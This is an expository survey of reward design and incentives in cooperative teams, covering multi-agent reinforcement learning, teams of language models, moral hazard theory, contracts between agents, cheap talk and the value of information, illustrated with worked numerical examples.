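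In one of the test games, Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. A patch that loses its last apple never recovers. Agents trained only on their own rewards stripped the patches bare. Willis and colleagues then increased the sharing in stages and continued training. The agents' total reward averaged 295 with s at 0.33 and 540 with s at 0.29. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents clean a river, the threshold was about 0.25. The thresholds in the two games correspond to weights of about 0.82 and 0.88 on the team average.

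These thresholds depend on how the agents learned as well as on their incentives. Willis and colleagues started from selfish behaviour to find a level of sharing that would let agents escape it. Agents that had only practised alone learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, although more slowly. Even after the seven Commons Harvest agents learned to cooperate, they collected fewer apples in total than one trained agent could alone. The experiments used five training runs per setting, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

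A third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows that agents can miss a good plan even when it is in their own interest. Eating a green mushroom rewards all five agents and makes more green mushrooms grow, so each agent benefits from eating them. But the benefit comes many steps later, and agents trained in the full group from the start almost always ate red ones instead, which reward only the eater. Agents trained in gradually larger groups learned to eat green mushrooms without any reward sharing.

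In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, training at the threshold worked better than giving all agents the same reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn more easily which of its actions helped when it keeps more of its own reward.

### Why designers give teammates different rewards

The credit assignment problem is working out which agent's actions earned a reward. Moghaddasi (2026) explains in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* that a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect can all lead to the same shared reward.

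Suppose that each of n agents independently adds 1 to the team's reward half the time. An agent's own contribution changes the reward by 1, but its teammates' contributions vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2, which is 1 in a team of 5 and 5 in a team of 101. The number of trials an agent needs to detect its own effect grows in proportion to the number of teammates. Until it detects that effect, it may learn to idle while the others produce the reward, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

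A difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer described in 1999, gives each agent the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had not acted:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a without agent i).

If two robots each empty a can worth 1 while a third does nothing, the common reward R is 2 for all three, but their difference rewards Dᵢ are 1, 1 and 0. Each robot's difference reward is R minus the reward the team would have received without that robot. In a one-shot problem, an agent can't affect the amount subtracted, so changing its action changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes R. The agents' rewards differ, but the game is a potential game with R as its potential.

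Difference rewards don't help with every task. If one crate robot pushes while the other stands still, removing the pusher changes nothing, so it earns 0, just as it would for standing still. Moghaddasi describes a later method, D++, that adds imagined copies of an agent to show what would happen if others joined in.

Moghaddasi tested difference rewards on a simulated wildfire, with eight agents acting as hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The simulator can replay a step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting. In each of eight pairs of runs, Moghaddasi trained agents with the same learning algorithm, using a common reward in one run and difference rewards in the other. The typical burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 26.6 percent with the common reward and 20.9 percent with difference rewards. The score was lower with difference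 rewards in every pair.

These rewards covered one step at a time, so they did not exactly match the team's objective over a whole fire. A crew that let a fire spread would have more burning to prevent later, and could in principle earn more reward. In practice, the clearer feedback seems to have mattered more than this mismatch.

Many designers can't replay events, so they train a neural network to estimate each agent's credit. In the wildfire experiment, a standard method of this kind did no better than using the common reward. The networks Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's total reward well, but they overestimated the effects of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42.

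Another approach is to start with separate rewards and gradually make them common. OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, used the same blend of own and average reward, with a weight called team spirit. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the designers ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, since only the team's success mattered, but that individual rewards, such as those for collecting gold, helped each player learn basic skills. A team spirit of 0 worked best at the very start of training, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. OpenAI later raised the weight to 1.

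### Credit in teams of language models

Researchers who train teams of language models face the same choice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classifies the rewards in 84 selected works and counts 15 hybrid designs and 10 with a shared reward. These counts don't show how common each design is in the field. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that designers have to divide credit among the agents as well as over time.

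Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in a team of two that solved mathematics problems. One agent planned and the other was supposed to do the reasoning, and training rewarded every turn according to the final answer. After training, the second agent often just summarised or copied the planner's message. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to that agent's message and checked how much the next message changed. The second agent's influence was much lower than in the untrained team. The team's score on 500 problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 percent, which is only three problems, so the influence measurements are stronger evidence of laziness than the scores.

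Both the common reward and the training formula caused the problem. The formula divided each turn's contribution by the number of turns, so a correct answer after two turns reinforced each turn twice as strongly as one after four. This favored conversations with a lazy agent, which tended to be shorter. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Individual credit can create a conflict with the team's goal. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares three ways to reward members of a team that looks for contradictions. A team reward gives a member who made only wrong claims as much as those who found the contradictions. Rewarding members for their own success gives full credit to everyone who reports the same finding. Shapley credit gives each member the average of what they add across every order in which the members could have joined, so two members who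 report the same finding split the credit.

Suppose that Member 1 is certain to report a finding worth 1. Member 2 can repeat it, or search elsewhere with a 40 percent chance of a new finding that is also worth 1. Member 2's expected reward is then:

| Reward | Repeat the finding | Search elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1 | 1.4 |
| Own success | 1 | 0.4 |
| Shapley credit | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0.4 |

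The team does better if Member 2 searches elsewhere, but Member 2 receives a larger reward for repeating the finding, whether it is rewarded for its own success or by Shapley credit. Shapley credit divides the team's reward exactly among its members, which difference rewards generally do not, but here it gives Member 2 a reason to depart from the team's best plan.

Some developers avoid dividing credit for a reward among agents. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct a group of helper agents while the helpers stayed fixed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained whole teams of up to nine agents on a single collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. The teams' average score on 16 benchmarks not used in their training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent.

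Zarov and colleagues' success is compatible with the wildfire results. They trained on large batches of attempts, which helps average out the noise from teammates. All nine agents also used the same underlying model, so it could learn from every agent's experience. They note that in earlier work on simpler cooperative tasks, agents trained only on the team's reward did as well as agents trained with methods designed to assign credit. A common reward can therefore be enough to train a team of this size, though the team might still learn faster or better with individual credit.

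## Free riding and payments that restore a shared objective

The agents in Zarov and colleagues' teams received only the team's reward. Members of a firm or partnership also bear private burdens, such as their own effort, so they may all value the team's output and still do less than would be best for the team.

Suppose two partners put in efforts e₁ and e₂ and produce an output worth e₁ + e₂. A partner who puts in effort e bears a private cost of e²/2. The partnership's surplus is its output minus both costs:

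e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 − e₂²/2.

Each partner's effort e has a marginal output of 1 and a marginal cost of e, so the surplus is highest when both efforts are 1. Output is then 2, each partner's cost is 1/2, and the surplus is 1.

If the partners split the output equally, each receives only half of what their own effort adds, so each stops at an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.75. Each partner ends up with 0.375, although both could have had 0.5, and neither can fix this alone. If both were putting in an effort of 1, either partner could free ride by cutting back to 1/2, which would raise their own payoff from 0.5 to 0.625 and lower the other's to 0.25.

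The problem gets worse as the team grows. When n partners split the output equally, each puts in an effort of 1/n, and the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n). Ten partners produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

### Why no division of the output works

The partners could try an uneven split or a bonus for reaching a target. Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no such rule makes efficient effort a Nash equilibrium if it always shares out exactly the output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes that fills gaps in the proof, gives the conditions:

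- The team has at least two members, and their pay can depend only on total output.
- The payments add up to the output at every level of output, including levels the team does not expect.
- Output rises smoothly with each member's effort, with no increasing returns.
- Each member cares only about money minus the cost of their own effort, which rises smoothly at a rate that never falls.
- The efficient plan requires some effort from everyone and yields a positive surplus.

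The partnership shows why. Suppose some rule made efforts of 1 an equilibrium. A partner who cut their effort to 0.9 would save 0.095 in cost, so the rule must lower that partner's pay by at least 0.095. But either partner could have caused an output of 1.9, so the rule must lower both partners' pay by at least that much, or at least 0.19 in total. Output has fallen by only 0.1, so the rule would have to leave some of the output unshared.

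Iwata's *Team production and constant share* shows that rules of this kind can never produce a higher surplus than fixed percentages. The best fixed percentages for the two partners are an equal split, so the highest surplus they can reach by dividing their output is 0.75.

### An outsider who absorbs the difference

The partners can do better if their payments don't have to add up to the output. Border suggests paying each partner a fixed amount if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. If each partner receives 0.9 when output is at least 2, a partner who puts in an effort of 1 nets 0.4, and one who does less is paid nothing.

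Efficient effort is now an equilibrium, but so is no effort, because a partner working alone would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.9. The threat is also hard to carry out, because if output came to 1.9, the partners would rather share it than throw it away. They could promise it to an outsider, but the outsider would then profit from their failure and could secretly pay one partner 0.85 to cut effort to 0.9. That partner would be better off, and the outsider would collect the 1.9.

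An outsider can also help when output depends partly on luck. *Roy Radner and incentive theory* (Maskin, 2001) describes two partners who can each work, at a cost of 3, or shirk. Output is either 12 or 0. The chance of 12 is 2/3 if both work, 1/3 if one works and zero if neither does. Each partner's work raises the chance of 12 by 1/3, so working is worthwhile only if that partner receives at least 9 more when output is 12 than when it is 0. Together the partners need a difference of 18, but output varies by only 12.

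An outsider can supply the missing 6 by adding 2 when output is 12 and collecting 4 when it is 0, so each partner receives 7 or pays 2. If both work, the outsider breaks even on average, since 2/3 × 2 = 1/3 × 4. Maskin presents this as Holmström's explanation for why firms separate ownership from management, with the owner as the outsider.

### When the output shows who shirked

The partners may not need an outsider if output reveals more about who worked. In a second example from Maskin, output can be 12, 8 or 0, and working again costs 3:

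| Who works | Chance of 12 | Chance of 8 | Chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Only Partner 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Only Partner 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Output can be 8 only if Partner 1 works, and 12 only if Partner 2 works. The partners can therefore agree that Partner 1 gets the whole output when it is 8 and Partner 2 gets the whole output when it is 12. Each expects 4 from working, at a cost of 3, and nothing from shirking, so both work. The payments always equal the output.

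*How to share it out* (2017) derives a rule that pays members exactly what the team produces and still leads to efficient effort, using only an imprecise ranking of how hard each member worked. The rule resembles a contest, but Holmström (1981), in the working-paper version of *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that competition between members is useful only for the information it provides.

The members' attitude to risk also matters, because the theorem assumes that they care only about average pay. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that when members dislike risk, a "massacre" contract can sometimes achieve efficient effort without an outsider. When output is low, the contract punishes every member except one, who receives what the others lose.

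### Paying everyone for the whole result

Groves had found a related remedy in 1973 for a different problem, in which members hide information. In one version, the head of an organisation uses reports from department managers to divide a resource among their departments. A manager whose pay depends on the department's own profit may lie to get more of the resource.

One of Groves's solutions pays each manager a fixed amount plus a positive share of the whole organisation's profit. This gives the managers a common reward, so none can gain by departing from the best plan, which includes reporting honestly.

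Suppose a machine would earn 6 in Department 1 and 10 in Department 2. If Manager 1's pay depended on Department 1's profit, the manager could gain by claiming the machine would earn 20 there. If the manager's pay depended on total profit, the same lie would lower that profit from 10 to 6.

Maskin describes a more general version, in which each department keeps its own profit and also receives the profits the others report for the chosen plan, minus a charge that its own report cannot affect. A manager then does best by reporting honestly, even if the others lie. For example, if Manager 2 claims the machine would earn only 4, an honest Manager 1 gets the machine and earns 6, but would receive only 4 by giving it up.

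Groves's original scheme of this second kind pays each department according to what the head expects the other departments to earn, given all the reports. A manager's pay therefore depends on what the other managers report, but it does not fall when one of them makes a bad decision. The proof requires that departments affect each other only through the head's decisions, and that one manager's private information reveals nothing about another's.

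Any positive share of profit works for Groves's managers because they have no private cost of effort. In the partnership, half the output is a positive share, but it leads to only half the efficient effort. Each partner must receive everything that their effort adds. A contract can do this by paying each partner the full output and charging each a fee of 1, which gives partner i

e₁ + e₂ − eᵢ²/2 − 1.

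Each partner's best effort is now 1, and each ends up with 0.5. Their payoffs are not quite a common reward, since each leaves out the other partner's cost. But neither partner can change the other's cost, so, as with difference rewards, any change in effort that raises a partner's own payoff raises the surplus by the same amount.

If both partners put in an effort of 1, the outsider pays out 4, receives 2 in fees and keeps the output of 2, so it breaks even. It gains 0.1 if output is 1.9 and loses 0.1 if output is 2.1. The fees and the outsider's gains and losses grow with the size of the team. With ten partners, each would pay a fee of 9, and the outsider would lose 0.9 if output rose by 0.1. The outsider still profits when output falls short, and each partner must be able to afford the fee.

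### Agents that share their rewards

Learning agents can sometimes avoid these costs because their designer can see each agent's whole reward. Suppose each partner subtracts the cost of their effort from their payoff and gives half of the remainder to the other partner. Each then receives half the surplus, so an effort of 1 is best for both, and no outsider is needed. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem because the partners share their costs as well as their output, so the payments depend on how hard each one worked. In most firms, nobody can measure those costs.

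Willis and colleagues used this kind of reward sharing in Commons Harvest and Clean Up. In one recorded Clean Up run, three agents cleaned the river at the start but left as soon as apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time. It picked no apples but received a share of the reward for every apple the others picked.

Agents can keep more of their own rewards if they share only with those who affect them. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes three players in a circle, each of whom can take 1 for themselves or give 3 to the next player. If everyone shares equally with the other two, each can keep up to 3/5 of their reward before taking becomes the better choice. If each shares only with the player who can give to them, they can keep up to 3/4. Both arrangements require a binding agreement and a currency that all the players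 value equally.

### Contracts between learning agents

Agents can also reward each other for particular actions. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes their rewards.

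In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, both get −1.5 when only one defects. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both have a reason to accept the contract because it raises each player's payoff from −2 to −1.

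Christoffersen and colleagues consider games in which every agent sees the full state. They prove that if a single agent proposes the contract and can choose from a rich enough set, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a joint policy that is a Nash equilibrium from every state onwards, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. Holmström's theorem does not apply because these contracts can depend on the agents' actions, or on states that reveal who deviated.

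The proposer keeps the whole gain from a contract, while the other agents get only what they would have had without one. If several agents can propose contracts, the total reward may fall short of its maximum, because an agent can use one contract to improve its position before another agent proposes.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one, cars approach a merge ahead of an ambulance. The ambulance loses 100 for every time step it is delayed, while each car loses 1. The cars have no reason to let the ambulance pass, but it can offer to pay them. Agents with contracts earned a much higher total in this game than agents trained selfishly. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total with all three group sizes, while selfish agents and agents that could only make voluntary gifts did not.

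In Clean Up, which was harder, ordinary training with contracts did poorly with four or eight agents, probably because the agents could not judge a contract until they had learned how to act under it. The researchers therefore trained the agents under random contracts first, then taught them to propose and accept contracts. In the three more complex games, this method at least matched a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in one two-agent game where there was little conflict to resolve. But the researchers had written most of each contract by hand. In Clean Up, for example, the agents only had to agree on a reward transfer of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed.

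### When the size of the rewards changes

A fixed payment can stop working if the rewards change. If every payoff in that prisoner's dilemma were ten times as large, a penalty of 1.5 would no longer deter anyone from defecting.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, base payments on the differences between agents' rewards. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its latest reward. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that figure, and the agents adjust their rewards accordingly. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0, repeated lone defection would lead to a reply of −3. The defector's reward then falls to 0 and the other player's rises to 3. This makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player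 does, and it remains so if all the payoffs grow or shrink together.

The researchers tested groups of 2, 4 and 12 agents, with 20 training runs for each setting. During training they made the rewards grow steadily, decay, jump in steps, or rise and fall by shrinking amounts. Cooperation under DRIVE hardly changed in the first three cases and recovered after brief dips in the fourth. A method with fixed payments of 1 did about as well when rewards stayed constant, but it withstood only steady growth, and only in the game with 12 agents.

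DRIVE depends on truthful replies. An agent that reports a false difference can impose a penalty on a neighbour that has cooperated.

### Repeated play without payments

Partners who expect to meet again can also discourage free riding without payments. Suppose the two partners split their output equally and, after each round, play another with probability δ. Each puts in an effort of 1 until output falls below 2, and 1/2 from then on. A partner who shirks gains 0.125 in that round and loses 0.125 in every later one. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so shirking brings no expected net gain if δ is at least 1/2.

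The partners do not need to know who shirked, since both suffer afterwards. Losing surplus in later rounds has the same effect as losing output to an outsider.

This remedy fails if everyone knows which round is the last. As *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* explains, nothing that happens in the last round can affect later play, so selfish players defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore cannot affect the last, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Even without a known last round, the bad outcome remains possible under repetition, because both partners putting in an effort of 1/2 in every round is still an equilibrium.

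When output depends partly on luck, punishing low output can also wipe out the gains from working together. In Maskin's first example, with equal shares, each partner expects to earn 1 per round if both work. A partner who shirks gains 1 and raises the chance of zero output from 1/3 to 2/3. To deter this, zero output must lead to future losses of at least 3 for each partner. But output is zero a third of the time even when both work, so these losses average at least 1 per round for each partner, which is as much as they earn by working.

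### Language models under different rules

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested several of these remedies on six language models. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a small traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. The researchers tried every combination of models three times and compared play without any remedy to play under four others:

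- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see their new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them under a published rule, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, and otherwise defect".
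- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a rule, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning rule. The scores below are averages over the four games, where 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

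| Remedy | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a remedy, almost every model defected nearly all the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, differed, cooperating about half the time in three of the games. Selection removed such cooperative models when there was no remedy, but favoured cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts. Mediation scored lower than contracts in the equal mix partly because GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest.

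Some models benefited more from contracts than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation yields, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that defected.

Reputation worked least well. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Results seemed worse with the fuller record, although the difference between 0.32 and 0.23 is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

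Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if all players prefer some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediation or contracts can produce that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and a reputation system with full records can do the same if another round is likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four remedies. Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts rule it out by letting only one agent propose a contract, which also gives that agent the whole gain from cooperation.

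## Whether teammates can rely on each other's reports

Members of a team with a common reward don't need special payments to make them report honestly, as Groves's managers did. Suppose only one of the two crate robots can see which side of the crate is clear, and they have agreed that a short beep means left and a long beep means right. Signaling the clear side with this code and then pushing from that side is a team-optimal plan, so neither robot can gain by sending a false beep or ignoring a true one.

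Economists call messages cheap talk when nobody can check them and they affect payoffs only by changing what the listener does. Controller 1's shifts in Witsenhausen's problem also carry information, but the team's objective penalizes the shifts themselves.

### What a shared payoff guarantees

Honest reporting is stable only if the listener also follows the plan. A common reward removes the motive to mislead a teammate who responds well to reports, but it can create a motive to adjust reports for one who doesn't. Suppose a robot reports its battery level to a teammate whose software wrongly adds 10 points to every figure. If the first robot knows about the error, it serves their shared objective best by reporting a level 10 points too low.

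A common reward also doesn't guarantee that the agents say anything useful. If the listener ignores every beep, the other robot gains nothing by using the code. If that robot beeps at random, the listener does best to ignore it. Random beeping that the listener ignores is therefore an equilibrium even though the robots' payoffs are identical, much like both players choosing Low in Hi-Lo.

A message or a better sensor cannot lower the best value a team can reach, because the agents can always ignore the extra information and use any joint policy they had before. In Dec-Tiger, for example, the team's best total reward rose as the agents shared more.

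In 1953, David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision a single decision-maker could face, given finitely many possible states and observations. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) explain in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* that this is true exactly when the second source is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first. A sensor that is right 85 percent of the time is better in this sense than one that is right 70 percent of the time, because reversing about 21 percent of the better sensor's readings at random would make it right only 70 percent of the time.

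In a team, it also matters how one member's information relates to another's. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) points out that private signals about the state can also help players correlate their actions. If two Dec-Tiger agents each listened once and then opened the door opposite the sound they heard, their expected reward on the second step would be about −12.2. If both always heard the same sound, still with 85 percent accuracy, it would be 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. The reward would be higher because they would never open different doors, even though neither would know more about where the tiger is.

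Lehrer and colleagues compare information by the highest payoff it makes possible. Agents that settle on a poor equilibrium may still do worse with more information than with less.

### How a small bias blurs a message

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens when the sender and receiver of a message want slightly different things. Suppose the head of an organisation must choose what share, a, of a fund to spend on a department. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the department knows it. The head's payoff is −(a − θ)², which is highest when a = θ. The department's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so the share it wants is always larger by b than the share the head wants.

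If b = 0, the department and the head have a common reward, and the department can report θ exactly. If b = 0.05 and the head believes every report, a department that needs 0.40 will ask for 0.45. A head who expects this will subtract 0.05, which gives the department a reason to ask for 0.50, and so on, so no rule for reporting θ exactly is stable.

A vaguer one can be. Suppose the department says only which of N intervals contains θ, and the intervals have boundaries 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives how many intervals are possible:

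1. The head answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, aᵢ = (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2.
2. A department exactly at a boundary must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side. Otherwise, departments just next to the boundary would name the wrong interval. The boundary department's favourite share must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, so tᵢ + b = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2.
3. Substituting the midpoints gives tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one before.
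4. If the first interval has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b. This total must be 1.
5. The first interval must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the head can distinguish at most three. Two intervals require b to be below 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, the head learns nothing and always chooses 1/2. The table gives the finest possible equilibrium for several values of b. The interval lengths for b = 0.01 and b = 0.12 come from *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026). The head's loss is the expected value of (a − θ)².

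| Bias b | Most intervals | Interval lengths | Head's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | – | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 to 0.263 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

The intervals are longest at the top of the range because the department is tempted to exaggerate its need. It can report a very small need quite precisely, but has to be vague about a great need to be believed.

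Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and gave a correct proof.

The department also suffers from not being believed. Its expected loss is always b² more than the head's, so it is 0.0184 when b = 0.05. If it could bind itself to report θ exactly, the head would lose nothing and the department would lose only 0.0025. But once it knows θ, it can gain up to 0.0025 by exaggerating to a head who trusts it, and even this small incentive rules out exact reporting. The head would also do better by letting the department decide, since the department would choose θ + b and the head would lose only 0.0025.

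*Truthful AI Advisors* uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models that give advice. These language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts, and they cannot commit in advance to a reporting policy that someone else can verify.

Both sides agree about which of these equilibria is best. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) restates Crawford and Sobel's result that, when θ is uniform, the sender and the receiver both have lower expected losses when there are more intervals. But the one-interval equilibrium, in which the head ignores the department, exists for every b.

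*Noisy talk* shows that, in this uniform model, a small amount of noise in the channel can raise welfare at almost every level of bias. At b = 1/4, ordinary messages convey nothing. But if the department can say "high" or "low", and half of all "high" messages arrive as "low", there is an equilibrium in which the department says "high" when θ is above about 0.28. The head chooses 0.64 after hearing "high" and 0.42 after hearing "low". The head's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.072, and the department's falls by the same amount. Because some "low" messages started out as "high", the head responds to them more generously, so a department with a small need has less reason to exaggerate.

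### When knowing more makes everyone worse off

Information can do harm even when nobody sends a message. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a game in which a card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then Player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, right or wrong. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

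If neither player knows the colour, Player 2 names whichever colour Player 1 did not, and each expects $3. If both have seen the card, both name its true colour and each gets $2. Both would do better if they ignored the card, but neither can count on the other to do so. Whatever Player 1 says, Player 2 does best by naming the true colour.

With a common reward, the same information would be harmless. If the players split their winnings equally, each would get $2 for matching guesses and $3 for different ones, so they would still choose different colours after seeing the card.

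In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, because when one player openly learns more, the other players' beliefs about that player change too. Neyman shows that learning more cannot leave a player worse off in equilibrium when both situations are modelled within one larger game, so that only that player's own information changes. In the card game, if only Player 1 has seen the card and Player 2 knows this, Player 2 copies the guess and both get $2. If Player 2 still believes that Player 1 is guessing blindly, Player 1 names the true colour and gets $6.

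Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that extra information is also harmless to the player who receives it in a zero-sum game, where the players' interests are completely opposed, though it may hurt the opponent. In the card game, the players' interests are partly opposed and partly shared. They compete for the $6, but they both lose when their guesses match.

### The forecast that destroys insurance

Public news can also remove an opportunity to share risk. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain in a wet season and none in a dry one, while a second farmer harvests 100 in a dry season and none in a wet one. Both seasons are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they end up with, so both dislike risk.

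If the farmers agree before the season to split whatever grows, each gets 50 sacks and a utility of about 7.07. If a forecaster announces the weather first, the farmer who expects a harvest has no reason to agree. Each farmer then has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, for an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 sacks for certain. Each would therefore give up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet until they had agreed.

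Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, reached this conclusion for risk-averse traders who can buy and sell claims on future crops. The harm depends on the news arriving before people trade, because later news cannot undo their trades. It also depends on people having no good use for the news. If the farmers could switch crops after hearing the forecast, the larger harvest might make up for the lost insurance.

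Hirshleifer also compared the value of news to one trader with its value to everyone. In a numerical example with identical traders and no production, if only one trader learns the future state, they can raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 by trading at the old prices, or to 10.88 with speculation. If everyone learns the state at once, prices change, all the traders keep what they had, and expected utility stays at 9.54. A trader may therefore spend money to learn something that is worth nothing to the group.

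Treating the farmers as one agent would hide the harm the forecast does. Together they always have 100 sacks, so a single owner of both farms would not care whether the forecaster spoke. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, proves a general version of this: when people share risks in competitive markets, and their total demand is what one imaginary owner of all their wealth would demand, better information makes everyone worse off, though the imaginary owner is indifferent to it. If the farmers had a common reward, such as the sum of their utilities, they would still split the harvest after the announcement, and the forecast would do no harm.

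### When more information helps everyone

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, give a condition under which such harm cannot happen. Take the lists of expected payoffs, one number for each player, that the players could achieve with the information they have. Suppose one list gives every player at least as much as any other list does. Then two things follow:

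- some Nash equilibrium gives the players exactly those payoffs;
- if the players had less information, no Nash equilibrium would give any player more.

A common reward always meets this condition, because all the players rank the lists in the same order. But players can also meet it without a common reward. Suppose the only possible outcomes are worth (10, 7), (4, 6) and (5, 3). The players disagree about whether (4, 6) is better than (5, 3), but (10, 7) is best for both. In the card game, by contrast, no outcome is best for both players, because only one of them can win the $6.

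Bassan and colleagues also prove a converse. For any set of possible payoffs that has a standard convex shape and contains no single best list, there is a game with those possible payoffs in which a player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. So once the players disagree about what is best, the possible payoffs alone cannot rule out harm from information, though information need not be harmful in every such game.

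### Facts that nobody mentions

An agent with no reason to lie may still fail to say what its teammates need to know. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s with hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, as *Consilience* (2026) explains, the facts everyone knows favour a worse option, but the group can identify the better one by combining facts that only individual members know. An analysis of many such studies found that human groups spend much more time on the facts everyone knows than on the others, and choose correctly much less often than groups whose members all have the full information.

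Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind for language models. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates or investments, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. Single agents with all the facts were nearly always right. Four voters tossing coins would give the better option at least three votes 31 percent of the time, so most of the models performed near or below chance after discussion.

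The task gave agents no reason to hide facts, unlike the study's experiment with agents that had incompatible instructions. The kind of bias that Crawford and Sobel studied therefore cannot explain the low scores.

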